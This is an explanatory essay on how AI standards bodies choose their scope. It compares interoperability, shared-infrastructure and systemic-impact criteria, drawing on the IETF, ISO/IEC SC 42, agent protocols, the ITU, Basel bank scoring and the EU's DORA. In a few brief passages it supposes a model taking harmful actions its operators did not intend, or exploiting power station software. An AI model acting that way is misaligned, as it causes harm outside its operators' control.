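# How AI standards bodies decide what they cover: interoperability, shared infrastructure or systemic impact

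## How a standards body sets its remit, and what systemic risk means

A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains agreed technical specifications or practices. Some have official standing, like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. Others are professional associations or industry groups. All of them need a scope criterion, a rule for deciding whether a system falls within their remit, and there are three obvious candidates for artificial intelligence (AI). A body could cover what separately built products need to work together, systems that many others depend on, or systems that could do large-scale harm. The choice matters because governments have begun to rely on AI standards in their laws, and because the committees that write the standards have limited time and expertise. If a body's criterion leaves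 out the most dangerous systems, it will write no standards for them.

### What a standard is

A standard is usually defined as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for "common and repeated use". A one-off audit of a single model is therefore not a standard, though the audit's method could become one. The definition comes from a vocabulary that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, uses the same definition.

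Firms mostly adopt standards voluntarily, but, as the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* points out, regulations and treaties can recognise them. The EU's AI Act, for example, leaves much of its detailed rulemaking to technical standard-setters, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*. Expert committees in these bodies negotiate everything about a standard, including its scope. The paper also notes that standards have long done more than make products connect, and now deal with safety, quality and the social effects of technology.

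One kind of AI standard, the evaluation standard, is an agreed way to test an AI system and report the result. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Agreement is useful because a single figure can mislead. If 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a classifier that labels every scan healthy is 99% accurate but finds no tumours. If one vendor reports accuracy and another reports the share of tumours found, a hospital cannot compare their results directly.

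A deployment standard sets agreed conditions and practices for releasing and running an AI system. The closest ISO/IEC standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers AI management systems. It applies to an organisation rather than a model and does not produce a test score. A firm that follows it assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and keeps reviewing how they perform. In practice, deployment standards and measurement standards depend on each other. For example, a rule that a hospital must withdraw a classifier once it misses too many tumours belongs in a deployment standard, but applying it requires an agreed way to count the misses.

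### How bodies fix their scope in practice

At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body behind many of the internet's core protocols, a working group begins with a charter, a short public text that sets out the problem, the documents the group will write and a rough timetable. The IETF's steering group approves the charter, and a group that wants to take on other work needs a new one. Alvestrand (2004), in *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, thought charters suited work with a bounded scope, such as specifying several rival protocols far enough for experiments to show which is better. For open-ended research with unknown chances of success, he suggested a research group instead. By that standard, a common format for reporting language-model test results would be a reasonable task for a working group, while the question of whether anyone can reliably detect deception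 in a model would probably fit better in a research group.

ISO and IEC, by contrast, first give a committee a standing scope and then let its members vote on each project within it. Their AI committee is SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee for information technology. The scope ISO publishes for SC 42 opens with "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence". Two further lines make SC 42 the focus of JTC 1's AI programme and a source of guidance for other committees that develop AI applications. The opening line dates from at least October 2017, when it appeared in a paper that IEC (2017) put to its management board because both parent organisations had to ratify the scope of any new JTC 1 subcommittee.

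A scope this short covers a great deal because, under the drafting rules ISO and IEC share, a scope that mentions no particular aspect of a subject covers the whole subject. The rules are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, in the edition of ISO/IEC (2026), which ISO (2026) scheduled to take effect on 5 October 2026. This rule appears among the instructions for committees on products, but SC 42's scope has the same form, a subject with no list of aspects. A note adds that the committee doesn't have to write anything, but if a document on some aspect proves necessary, only that committee will prepare it. The scope statement therefore mainly divides territory between committees. The drafting rules also bar the statement from setting priorities. A committee's scope may be limited by the purpose or characteristics of the products it covers, so a committee for highly capable models only would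 be formally possible, but a committee for all of AI cannot write into its scope that dangerous models come first.

Committees select projects at the next stage, the new work item proposal. National members, the committee's secretariat, other committees, the management board and certain outside organisations with liaison status can make a proposal. For SC 42, those organisations include the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Proposers must show how the project fits the committee's business plan or explain why it doesn't. Members then normally have 12 weeks to vote.

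Acceptance requires approval from at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those who approved must also commit experts to the work. This threshold applies to SC 42, which had 49 participating members according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

The counting rules can change the outcome. Abstentions and negative votes without a written justification don't count. Suppose 15 of the 49 members abstain, 22 vote yes and 12 vote no. If all 12 justify their votes, the proposal has 22 of 34 votes, about 65%, and fails. If two of them don't, it has 22 of 32, about 69%, and passes, provided five of the 22 supply experts. The secretariat is not allowed to judge the quality of a justification.

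This procedure has no fixed step for weighing how much harm a standard might prevent. The Directives list material that proposers can use to justify a project, including evidence about the extent or magnitude of an economic, technological, societal or environmental issue. The same item suggests estimating how many copies of the standard might sell. Proposers should consider the list but need not follow it strictly. ISO/IEC set firmer rules for scheduling, giving priority to standards on which other standards depend and the highest priority to projects with a significant effect on international trade.

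SC 42 does consider harm. At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, it resolved to include societal concerns in its programme, and its recent new projects cover the reporting of AI incidents and the risks of generative AI. But it has no criterion for putting such work ahead of other work. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee sets its priorities from members' contributions, yearly planning by its subgroups, workshops, liaisons, outreach and a collection of over 185 use cases. That is a sensible way to find out what people want from AI standards. The committee will take up a severe risk if a participant raises it and five national members can each provide an expert.

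### The scope sentence of RFC 3935

In RFC 3935, the IETF's mission statement, Alvestrand calls the meaning of "for the Internet" a very difficult issue, since people use the internet for many things that the IETF has neither the interest nor the competence to standardise. He suggests, as "perhaps the fairest balance", that the IETF cover "protocols and practices" whose secure and scalable implementations people expect either to achieve "wide deployment and interoperation" on the internet or to become part of its infrastructure.

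The small words carry much of the meaning. "And" joins deployment to interoperation, while "or" separates that pair from infrastructure. Write D for wide deployment, I for interoperation and F for forming part of the infrastructure, each of them an expectation about secure and scalable implementations. A protocol or practice is then in scope if

(D and I) or F.

The IETF's first test requires both wide deployment and interoperation. A file format that one company uses in a billion copies of its own product fails because it doesn't involve interoperation. A protocol that connects equipment from three makers in a handful of factories also fails, since it isn't widely deployed. Something that most users never see, such as the system for routing traffic between networks, can qualify solely as part of the Internet's infrastructure. Because the criteria are based on expected use, the IETF can take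 up a protocol before it is widely deployed, but it has to rely on a forecast.

Two of the three candidate criteria for AI are recognisable here. (D and I) is the interoperability criterion with a threshold for size. This fits Alvestrand's account of a standard's purpose, which is that multiple products "are able to work together" for the internet's users. F is close to the shared-infrastructure criterion but leaves out substitutability, which is how quickly and fully those who depend on a system could switch to another. Infrastructure with five ready replacements therefore satisfies F just as well as infrastructure with none.

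The third criterion, systemic impact, is missing. Neither half of the sentence mentions how much damage a failure would do, or to whom. The closest wording is "secure", along with a passage elsewhere in the document that defines quality partly as making specifications likely to be effective and "not harmful to the Internet as a whole". These requirements apply to how well the IETF writes a specification once it has taken on a subject, and don't help it choose the subject. Wide deployment sometimes indicates potential harm, since more people suffer when a popular protocol breaks. But a widely deployed protocol for sharing calendar entries can fail without much consequence, and a tool that could do great harm may have very few users.

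Alvestrand then adds a limit based on competence. The IETF should not try to lead where it lacks the competence to make technically sound standards and cannot gather it. Present ignorance alone is therefore no reason to decline if the right people would come when asked. The limit applies only to leading, so the IETF can still contribute to somebody else's work.

For AI, this limit may matter as much as the criterion before it. A group of network engineers could probably agree on how two AI agents should exchange messages. But judging whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon requires biologists and security specialists, some of whose evidence is secret, and a body of volunteers who work in public may be unable to bring them together. ISO and IEC similarly require experts from five members. If the relevant knowledge demonstrably exists in only a very few member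 countries, a committee can ask the management board to accept a project with experts from fewer members. A committee on the most advanced AI models might need that exception often.

Being within a standards body's scope is a much weaker condition than being regulated. Alvestrand states that an IETF standard implies no attempt to mandate or police its use. Designation, in which an authority formally decides that a named system or company falls under a set of rules, is a separate act with its own consequences.

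### Three criteria, for systems and for interfaces

Adapted to AI, the three criteria give a standards body different remits. The interoperability criterion covers what separately built products need to work together. The shared-infrastructure criterion covers what many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. The systemic-impact criterion covers what could cause serious harm across a society or market, by whatever route.

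Suppose that most of a country's banks check payments for fraud with one company's model, each through that company's private connection. The shared-infrastructure criterion covers the model if the banks would need months to move to another. The systemic-impact criterion also covers it if a long failure would stop payments on a large scale. The case under the interoperability criterion is weak, because the banks' software already works with the one supplier and nobody is asking for it to work with others. Another developer might have a model that it has never released, but that could find and exploit flaws in the software of power stations. Only the systemic-impact criterion covers that model, because nothing connects to it and nobody depends on it.

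In the example of the banks, a body that has decided the fraud model matters must also decide what to standardise. It could write a specification for the interface, the point at which two separately built systems exchange data or instructions, so that any bank could plug in any supplier's model. Here, the interface is where a bank's payment software sends a transaction to the model and receives a score. The body could also write an evaluation standard for the model itself. Neither standard replaces the other, because a perfectly specified interface will still transmit any wrong score the model produces, and testing the model thoroughly does not make it easier for a bank to change supplier.

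The two choices still affect each other. A common interface makes it easier to switch models, and there is less reason to treat a model as shared infrastructure if customers can replace it in an afternoon. So a body that covers the interface may reduce the need to cover the system behind it. But an interface standard only helps if there is another model worth switching to and its supplier has capacity for new customers.

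Not every important AI system has an interface that needs a standard. NIST observed in 2024 that AI technologies, unlike communications technologies, often do not depend on standardised interfaces and protocols to work. It left open the possibility that standards for access to models, or for plug-ins that work across several language models, might still become important. A body with a background in networking, such as the IETF, naturally looks for interfaces, while a body that starts from severe harm will usually look at the system first and may find no interface worth its attention.

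### Two routes to systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure seriously harms many organisations or society at large. The term covers two rather different things.

The older meaning of systemic risk comes from finance. When a bank fails, the institutions that lent to it lose money, and some of them may fail in turn. Others sell assets in a hurry, which pushes down prices, so even banks with no link to the first one lose value on what they own. The damage comes from the connections, even if nobody intended harm and the first bank did nothing spectacular. The equivalent in AI is a failure that spreads through dependence. If a model that thousands of businesses rely on goes down, or its supplier ships a flawed update, all of them are affected at once.

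A little arithmetic shows why dependence changes the risk even when each supplier is just as reliable as before. Imagine 1,000 firms, each with its own AI system that fails on 1% of days, independently of the rest. On a typical day about 10 firms are in trouble, and a day with 100 in trouble will practically never come. Now let all 1,000 use the same system, which also fails on 1% of days. The average is still 10 firms a day. But on 99 days out of 100 nothing happens, and on the remaining day every firm fails together. What the failure then costs depends on how long it lasts for the people affected. As a first approximation,

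total harm = number of dependants × loss per hour × hours until service returns or they switch.

The last factor depends partly on substitutability. If the firms can move to another supplier within an hour, even a large number of dependants may not indicate much systemic risk.

The other route to systemic risk is direct large-scale harm from a capable model. A person can use the model to attack a water system or develop a pathogen, or the model itself can take harmful actions that its operators did not intend. The victims may not be customers or even know the model exists, so the number of dependants and how fast they could switch are no guide to the damage. The risk depends on what the model can do, who can get access to it (including by theft) and how well its safeguards hold. This sense of "systemic risk" has become common in AI policy, and the EU's AI Act ties the term to the high-impact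 capabilities of general-purpose models.

Both routes can play a part in a single event. Somebody might use a capable model to break into a cloud provider, and the harm would then spread to the customers who depend on it. A popular general-purpose model may also be dangerous through both its capabilities and people's reliance on it. It still helps to separate the routes when setting a remit, because evidence of one may not reveal the other. For example, market share and switching times may show that a reliable transcription service is a serious point of weakness for a country's hospitals, but a test of dangerous capabilities would not detect this.

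The best criterion for identifying systemic risk therefore depends partly on which route to harm is meant. If the concern is failure that spreads, the shared-infrastructure criterion covers the relevant facts. The interoperability criterion is somewhat relevant too, since interfaces affect how far a failure spreads and how easily people can escape it. If the concern is direct harm, both criteria can miss a model that has no customers. The systemic-impact criterion covers both routes by definition, but someone still has to judge which systems could cause harm, preferably before they do.

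## The case for covering what must work together

A committee can apply the interoperability criterion by finding out who needs to connect to whom and whether a shared specification would help them, without having to judge which AI systems could do harm.

A shared standard often greatly reduces the amount of software needed to connect products. Suppose 10 companies make AI assistants and 200 others run services that an assistant might use, such as calendars, payment systems and stock databases. Without a standard, connecting every assistant to every service takes 10 × 200 = 2,000 pieces of custom software. If everyone follows one specification, each company writes its own side once, and the total falls to 10 + 200 = 210. In general, connecting n products to m others takes n × m connectors without a standard and n + m with one.

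The formula also shows when a standard is a waste of effort. One assistant and one service need only a single connector, so a general specification would just give the two companies more to write. Hardie (2003) suggested a similar condition in *An Outline Proposal for the Means to Accomplish the IETF's Ends*. Apart from infrastructure protocols, the IETF would develop a protocol if it met a previously unmet need and an interoperable standard was "critical or of very significant value". The outline never became policy, but a committee could apply its condition by finding out who is waiting for the standard.

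A specification of this kind needs little outside enforcement. If a calendar service sends dates in the wrong format, assistants cannot read them, and the service loses users until it fixes the fault. A standards body can therefore work without inspectors, as the IETF does. The remit also has a clear limit, because the committee specifies only what passes between products and leaves each product's internal design to its maker.

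### Two implementations from different code bases

Interoperability also gives a standards body a way to check its own work. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, set out the IETF's version of the check. A specification begins as a Proposed Standard and can advance to Internet Standard if it meets four criteria:

1. At least two independent implementations work together, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience.
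2. The specification has no reported errors that would stop a new implementation from working with those already in use.
3. It has no unused features that make implementation much more complex.
4. If implementers need patented or otherwise controlled technology, there have been at least two separate and successful uses of the licensing process.

Independence matters because a team that writes both ends of a connection makes the same unwritten assumptions at both. For example, a specification might say that an agent's permission to spend money expires "after 60", with no unit. One team might read this as seconds and another as minutes. Each team's own programs would work together, and the fault would appear only when one team's program connected to the other's. If two teams share only the text and their programs work together, the text probably contains what an implementer needs.

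The criteria apply only at the second level of the process, and Housley and colleagues reported that the vast majority of specifications never leave the first. The 1996 rules required a report documenting that two implementations from different code bases worked together. The 2011 revision dropped the report because the IETF accepted deployment and use as sufficient evidence. Most testing therefore happens through use in the market, often after people have come to rely on a protocol. A draft revision from the IETF (2024) still describes an Internet Standard as having "multiple, independent, and interoperable implementations".

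The test also applies to a text that somebody has already decided to write, so it can guide the choice of subject only indirectly. If nobody can name two likely implementers, a proposal is probably not ready.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technologies, also includes "implementation and interoperability experience" in its procedure, according to its *Process Document* (2023). W3C (2025) later removed one stage but kept the qualifications for a finished standard. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* notes that groups must still demonstrate interoperable implementations.

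But people at W3C disagree about what counts as an implementation. *Implementation*, a page on the consortium's wiki, traces some formal objections to this disagreement. Several browsers built on one engine, the program that turns a page's code into what a reader sees, may amount to a single implementation. The same problem arises when AI agents all use one company's software library for a protocol. Two teams that ask the same AI model to write their code may also be less independent than they look.

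### The interfaces of an AI agent

The interoperability criterion covers much more now that AI agents carry out tasks in several steps by operating other software. These agents are a large exception to NIST's remark that AI often works without standardised interfaces. An agent that buys parts for a factory, for example, needs several such interfaces.

The agent first has to look up what the factory has in stock. This requires an agent-to-tool protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the stock database's server, and the server returns a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool, the software sends the server a request to use it, and the result goes back to the model.

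The factory's agent then asks a supplier's agent for a quote. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a machine-readable card that lists its skills and address. Another agent can read the card, send a task and receive updates until the work is finished. Neither company has to reveal how its agent works inside.

Before accepting an order, a supplier needs to know whose agent placed it and how much that agent may spend. Identity and permissions meet the interoperability criterion because one company issues them and another has to check them. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software and standards projects, now hosts the Agent Name Service, which is meant to give agents a verifiable identity and help others find them.

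If 10,000 valves then arrive instead of 100, the two companies will want to compare records. A common log format lets an investigator match up the two agents' actions. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would host TRACE, a specification for such records from the software company OPAQUE and four partners. A TRACE record links the software that ran, the policies in force and the tools the agent used, and others can verify it cryptographically. A common incident-report format would let the companies pass their account to an insurer or a regulator, who could count similar cases.

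Standards for records are less self-enforcing than standards for live connections. An agent that does not follow MCP cannot use the tool, but one that omits the human approver's name from its log still works, and nobody notices until something goes wrong. Someone who receives the records has to enforce the format, for example an insurer that refuses claims with incomplete logs.

By late 2026, the Linux Foundation hosted both main protocols, MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 for the technical interoperability of agents, with MCP among its first projects, according to Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles*. When OPAQUE joined the Agentic AI Foundation in July, it reported that the foundation had more than 200 members (OPAQUE, 2026).

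The older bodies are at an earlier stage. Engineers have submitted drafts to the IETF on how agents should identify themselves and communicate, but anyone can submit a draft, and submission doesn't mean the IETF endorses it. W3C has a community group on agent protocols, but the group's reports are not W3C standards. In 2026, NIST started an initiative on agent standards whose aims include security and interoperability.

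The IETF might take on only part of a protocol like MCP. Under the draft revision of its process, when another organisation has developed a protocol, the IETF normally standardises how to apply it on the internet, not the protocol itself.

Popularity should not count as meeting the independent-implementation test. OPAQUE's partners can cite nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in its first 10 weeks, as reported in the Linux Foundation announcement. Those downloads indicate interest, but they could all be of the same code.

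### Test results that other evaluators can use

The criterion can be extended to test results that separate organisations exchange. Two programs interoperate if each can use the other's output, and by the same reasoning, two evaluators interoperate if each can rely on the other's results without repeating the tests. The number of public evaluators strengthens the case. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, 11 jurisdictions have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies that test models.

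Different evaluators' results often can't be compared directly because they test under different conditions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice computer system on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report about 10%. Another that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Both results are correct, but a government that reads them without knowing the conditions might think they describe different models.

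OpenAI published recommendations on this problem in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). According to the summary in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, evaluators of the most capable models increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, what tools and surrounding software it had, how they drew out its capabilities, what resources they allowed and how they checked the results.

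The independent-implementation test has a counterpart in AI evaluation. Two laboratories test the same model using the same written method, each drawing 200 tasks at random from a large pool. If the model's true success rate is 60%, their scores will differ by less than about 10 percentage points in 95% of such comparisons. A gap of 25 points would suggest that the written method leaves out something important. Close agreement would show only that the method is clear, since both laboratories could be measuring the wrong thing.

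The Appia Foundation is trying to make evidence about AI systems reusable in this way. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 17 June 2026 with 13 members, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and Siemens. It plans to translate the requirements in existing standards from ISO/IEC and others into criteria that an assessor can check. Its specifications have two layers, one for the requirements and one for how to evaluate them. OpenAI describes the aim as making safety and evaluation practices "interoperable across organizations, jurisdictions, and the supply chain".

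Clubic uses a recruitment tool to illustrate the problem. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a third connects it to the employer's personnel system, and the employer's staff configure it. A rejected candidate who wants to know why may not know which of them to ask. Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member of Appia, explains that Appia's specifications would first have to settle what an assessor is examining and who is responsible for which part, and define what counts as good specifically enough to test.

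The model's developer would then show that the parts it controls conform. The other companies could rely on that evidence and add their own, which Appia calls "evidence pass-through". Each company remains accountable for its own role.

The Appia Foundation treats conformity as a technical result, not a legal status, and claims no regulatory authority. It has not committed to running assessment schemes. Members were still drafting the specifications at the launch, and Nemko Digital said detailed versions were planned for August 2026.

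Clubic also pointed out that the founders include suppliers whose practices the EU's AI Act is meant to regulate, so they are writing rules they will have to follow. Appia plans an advisory board with academics, governments and civil society, but Appia's members write the specifications.

Evidence pass-through also has a technical weakness. Companies save work by reusing the developer's test result, but they then all depend on the original test being sound. If it was flawed, a thousand products may carry the same false assurance.

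This extended version also removes much of the criterion's built-in limit on what a body covers. Somebody might want to compare the results of almost any test of an AI system, so a body that made comparability its rule could write evaluation standards for every AI system. Appia instead bases its limits on the obligations that laws, contracts and other standards already impose.

### The dispute over the ITU's mandate

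Governments have argued over a similar boundary at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its member states set its mandate, and many want it to do more on AI.

The ITU's conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which allows the ITU to work on AI "within its mandate and core competencies". The ITU may study how AI can make telecommunications more efficient, and it may foster the telecommunications networks and services that AI needs. The resolution also acknowledges that other organisations, including the joint committee of ISO and IEC, are writing AI standards within their own mandates.

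This wording suited those who feared a broader role for the ITU. USCIB, an American business association, had been wary of extending the ITU's programme to AI because poorly scoped policies could stifle innovation and favour particular technologies. It supported work on AI in telecommunications, which it saw as within the agency's competence. The ITU's 2025 development conference kept the link to telecommunications. CTU's *WTDC Alignment for the Americas* (2025) lists the conference's new Resolution 91 under the title "Artificial intelligence technologies in telecommunication development". MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that Egypt proposed the resolution, which provides for technical assistance and training, mainly for developing countries.

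The argument resurfaced ahead of the ITU's next plenipotentiary conference, its highest decision-making meeting, in Doha in November 2026. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed expanding the ITU's mandate into areas already managed by multistakeholder organisations, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. The Internet Society helps to fund one such organisation, the IETF, so it has a stake in the outcome. But its concern is reasonable, because developers might face two incompatible standards if the ITU and the IETF both specified how agents communicate.

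The 179 participating states reached consensus in Doha on promoting the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), they also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" information and communication technologies. By that account, the link to telecommunications remained, at least for standards.

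The link can be interpreted broadly, however, because nearly every AI service runs over a network. A government that wanted the ITU to standardise agent protocols could make a respectable case under the 2022 wording, but it would have much more trouble making one for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Interoperability helps identify subjects that suit standardisation, but it does not determine which body should take them. The ITU, the IETF, W3C and the Linux Foundation could all claim agent protocols.

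### The closed model with one maker

The main objection to the interoperability criterion is that it can leave out the most dangerous systems, such as an unreleased model that could exploit flaws in power station software. A shared specification for that model would save no work, and a second, independent implementation would be another dangerous model. A more careful reading of the criterion would not bring the model into scope.

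Defenders can reply that even a closed model must act through interfaces. To damage a power station, it must run code through a tool, send traffic across a network, log in to the station's systems and issue a command they accept. Standards can require a control at each of these points. The tool can reject requests beyond the model's permissions, and the station can require a verified identity and a human's approval for dangerous commands. Logs can record what happened. The station's operator can adopt many of these controls without the developer's cooperation, which matters if a thief is running the model.

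This is a good argument for covering permissions and identity early. It applies less to attackers who exploit faults in the receiving software, since they may bypass the check for identity or approval. It also doesn't help much when the harm comes from advice. A model needs only a screen to explain to someone how to make a pathogen, and a standard for transmitting text doesn't affect whether the text is dangerous. Common protocols can also help failures spread, because they connect systems that were previously separate.

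The reply also changes what the body covers by bringing the tool connection and the power station's login into scope. Both would be in scope for a harmless model too, so a committee could write excellent standards for them without knowing this particular model exists.

The need for comparable testing is a more direct reason to cover the unreleased model. OpenAI already works with government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom. If institutes in both countries tested the model and needed to compare their findings, the extended criterion would cover a standard for evaluating it, even though it had no customers. The criterion would help them compare results, but they would presumably have chosen to test the model because somebody already suspected it was dangerous.

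## The case for covering what many others depend on

A component can matter to a whole economy without being sophisticated or dangerous. Suppose 3,000 insurers and hospitals send scanned letters to one company, whose AI model turns them into text for other software to read. A clerk could do the same task. But if the model stops working, claims and referrals pile up at all 3,000 organisations, and those with no other supplier ready have to wait for the company to fix it. The shared-infrastructure criterion puts this model in a standards body's remit because so many organisations depend on it, and the committee doesn't have to show that the model itself is dangerous.

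Customers will probably not solve the problem on their own. An insurer choosing a supplier weighs the price, the quality and the cost of its own downtime, but it has little reason to consider that its choice makes the supplier a bigger point of failure for everyone else. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, bases its rules for the largest banks on a similar concern that a decision can be rational for one institution but bad for the system, because the institution ignores the harm to others. Firms adopt a connection standard because their products won't connect without it, but they have no comparable incentive to keep a spare supplier. A standards body that covers continuity therefore does work that the market tends to neglect.

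### Dependants, functions and time to switch

To apply the criterion, a committee has to find out who depends on a system, for which functions, and how fast they could replace it.

A supplier's customer list can leave out many of those who depend on it. If ten companies each sell AI software to a different 10% of a country's law firms, no seller looks dominant. But if seven of those companies run their software on the same cloud provider, 70% of the law firms depend on that provider, and many of them have no contract with it.

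A model's function matters because the same model can be trivial in one use and vital in another. A bank might use it both to draft staff newsletters and to decide which payments to block. The bank can manage without newsletters for a week, but it can't stop checking payments for an afternoon. A committee that counts only users would treat the two uses alike.

Substitutability is harder to judge, since a switch that is easy for one customer may be impossible for all of them at once. Suppose a supplier with 40% of the market fails, and the rivals serving the other 60% can each take on 10% more work. Their spare capacity is 6% of the market, enough for only 15% of the failed supplier's customers. Any one of those customers could have tested its backup supplier beforehand and found that it worked perfectly, because the others weren't switching at the same time.

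### The Basel Committee's score for banks

Finance has the most developed methods for measuring this kind of dependence. The Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* describes a score for identifying banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The committee takes data from a large sample, mainly the 75 biggest banks, and scores each bank in five categories that count for 20% each:

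- Size, which is the bank's total exposures.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity, which is what the bank owes and is owed outside its home country.
- Interconnectedness, which covers its dealings with other financial institutions and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability, which covers the services it provides to others, such as payments and custody (holding securities on behalf of investors).
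- Complexity, which covers derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and certain securities.

Most categories contain several indicators. For each one, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000:

indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount ÷ sample total.

A bank with 3% of the total therefore scores 300. The committee averages the indicators within each category, giving some in the substitutability category less weight, and then averages the five categories. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list.

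An invented bank that specialises in custody has exposures of €450 billion, out of €112,282 billion for the sample, so it scores 40 for size. It holds €34.2 trillion of the sample's €227.9 trillion in custody, or 15%, which gives 1,500 on that indicator. It handles 3% of payments, which gives 300, and does no underwriting or trading. Custody and payments each make up a third of the substitutability category, so the bank scores 1,500 ÷ 3 + 300 ÷ 3 = 600 there, but the Basel Committee caps this category at 500. The sample totals are for the end of 2024 and come from the committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The shares in the other three categories are assumptions.

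| Category | Share of sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.4% | 40 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.6% | 60 |
| Interconnectedness | 0.9% | 90 |
| Substitutability | 15% of custody, 3% of payments | 600, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 0.4% | 40 |

The overall score is (40 + 60 + 90 + 500 + 40) ÷ 5 = 146. That puts the bank on the list, in the lowest group, whose members must hold extra capital worth 1% of their risk-weighted assets. Without its custody and payments business, it would score 46 and fall far short of qualifying. A bank with the same share of every total would need 1.3% of each to qualify, including exposures of about €1,460 billion, more than three times the custody bank's.

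Real custody banks look rather like this. State Street (2025) reported total assets of $371 billion in September 2025, but it held or administered $51.66 trillion for its clients. It is in the lowest group of the 2026 list of global systemic banks, alongside the far larger Wells Fargo, according to the table in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). The list has 29 banks, and JPMorgan Chase ranks highest, according to Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). Keeping records of who owns which shares is dull work, but a pension fund can't easily move its assets to another custodian in the week that its own collapses.

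The score measures the effect of a bank's failure and leaves out its likelihood. A cautious bank and a reckless one with the same figures get the same score. The Basel Committee compares this to estimating the loss if a borrower defaults, without estimating the chance of default. Supervisors may adjust a score in exceptional cases, but they must consider only the impact of failure.

The Basel approach has a large advantage for AI because a committee can follow it without a long record of how often a given model fails in ways that matter. Nobody has such a record, and developers replace models before one can build up. The approach also doesn't exempt suppliers for being reliable. Exempting them would be a mistake, because reliability attracts customers, and a rare failure then does more harm.

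The score's substitutability indicators would transfer less well to AI. They measure market share, on the reasoning that a dominant provider is harder to replace, but not how long a customer would need to switch. That reasoning is plausible for custody, but a popular AI model might have a near-equivalent that customers could start using the same day.

Averaging also lets a supplier with many customers score high even if they could easily replace it. Suppose supplier A has 3,000 customers who could switch in an hour, and supplier B has 300 who would need three months. If both fail for 24 hours, A's customers lose 3,000 hours of service in total, and B's lose 300 × 24 = 7,200. If each lost hour does every customer the same harm, B's failure does more than twice the damage with a tenth of the customers. A score for AI suppliers should probably multiply the number of dependants by how long they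 would be without service, instead of averaging the two.

The committee, however, capped substitutability's effect on a bank's score because it was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than the committee had intended. The trade publication Risk.net reported, in *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score*, that five American banks had reached the cap and that it had kept JPMorgan out of the top group for twelve years running. Such a cap would make little sense for a standards body whose remit is based on what people can't replace.

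Banks can also lower their scores by temporarily shrinking the amounts that count towards them, which is known as window-dressing. This was enough of a problem that the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against it in October, along with a consultation on reviewing the method. An AI company could similarly split one service into several products, each below the threshold.

### The EU's list of critical technology providers

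The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a closer model for AI, because it deals with the technology companies that financial firms buy from. Three EU supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which of these companies are critical. Article 31 of the act gives them four criteria:

1. The effect on financial services if the provider suffered a large-scale failure, given how many financial firms use it and the value of those firms' assets.
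2. The systemic importance of the firms that rely on it.
3. How far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, including indirectly through subcontractors.
4. Its substitutability, which covers both the lack of real alternatives and the difficulty of moving data and work to one.

These criteria match the questions about dependants, functions and switching almost exactly. The last criterion addresses switching more directly than anything in the Basel score, because it counts the cost, time and risk of moving. The second criterion is also useful, because a provider with only four customers can be critical if those customers are the four largest banks.

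The authorities have unusually good data. Financial firms must keep registers of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT), and the authorities started from these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* describes the two-step assessment that followed, covering providers' systemic relevance, substitutability, concentration and range of services. A provider has six weeks to object before the decision becomes final. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists several exemptions, including for providers that serve only their own corporate group or only one country.

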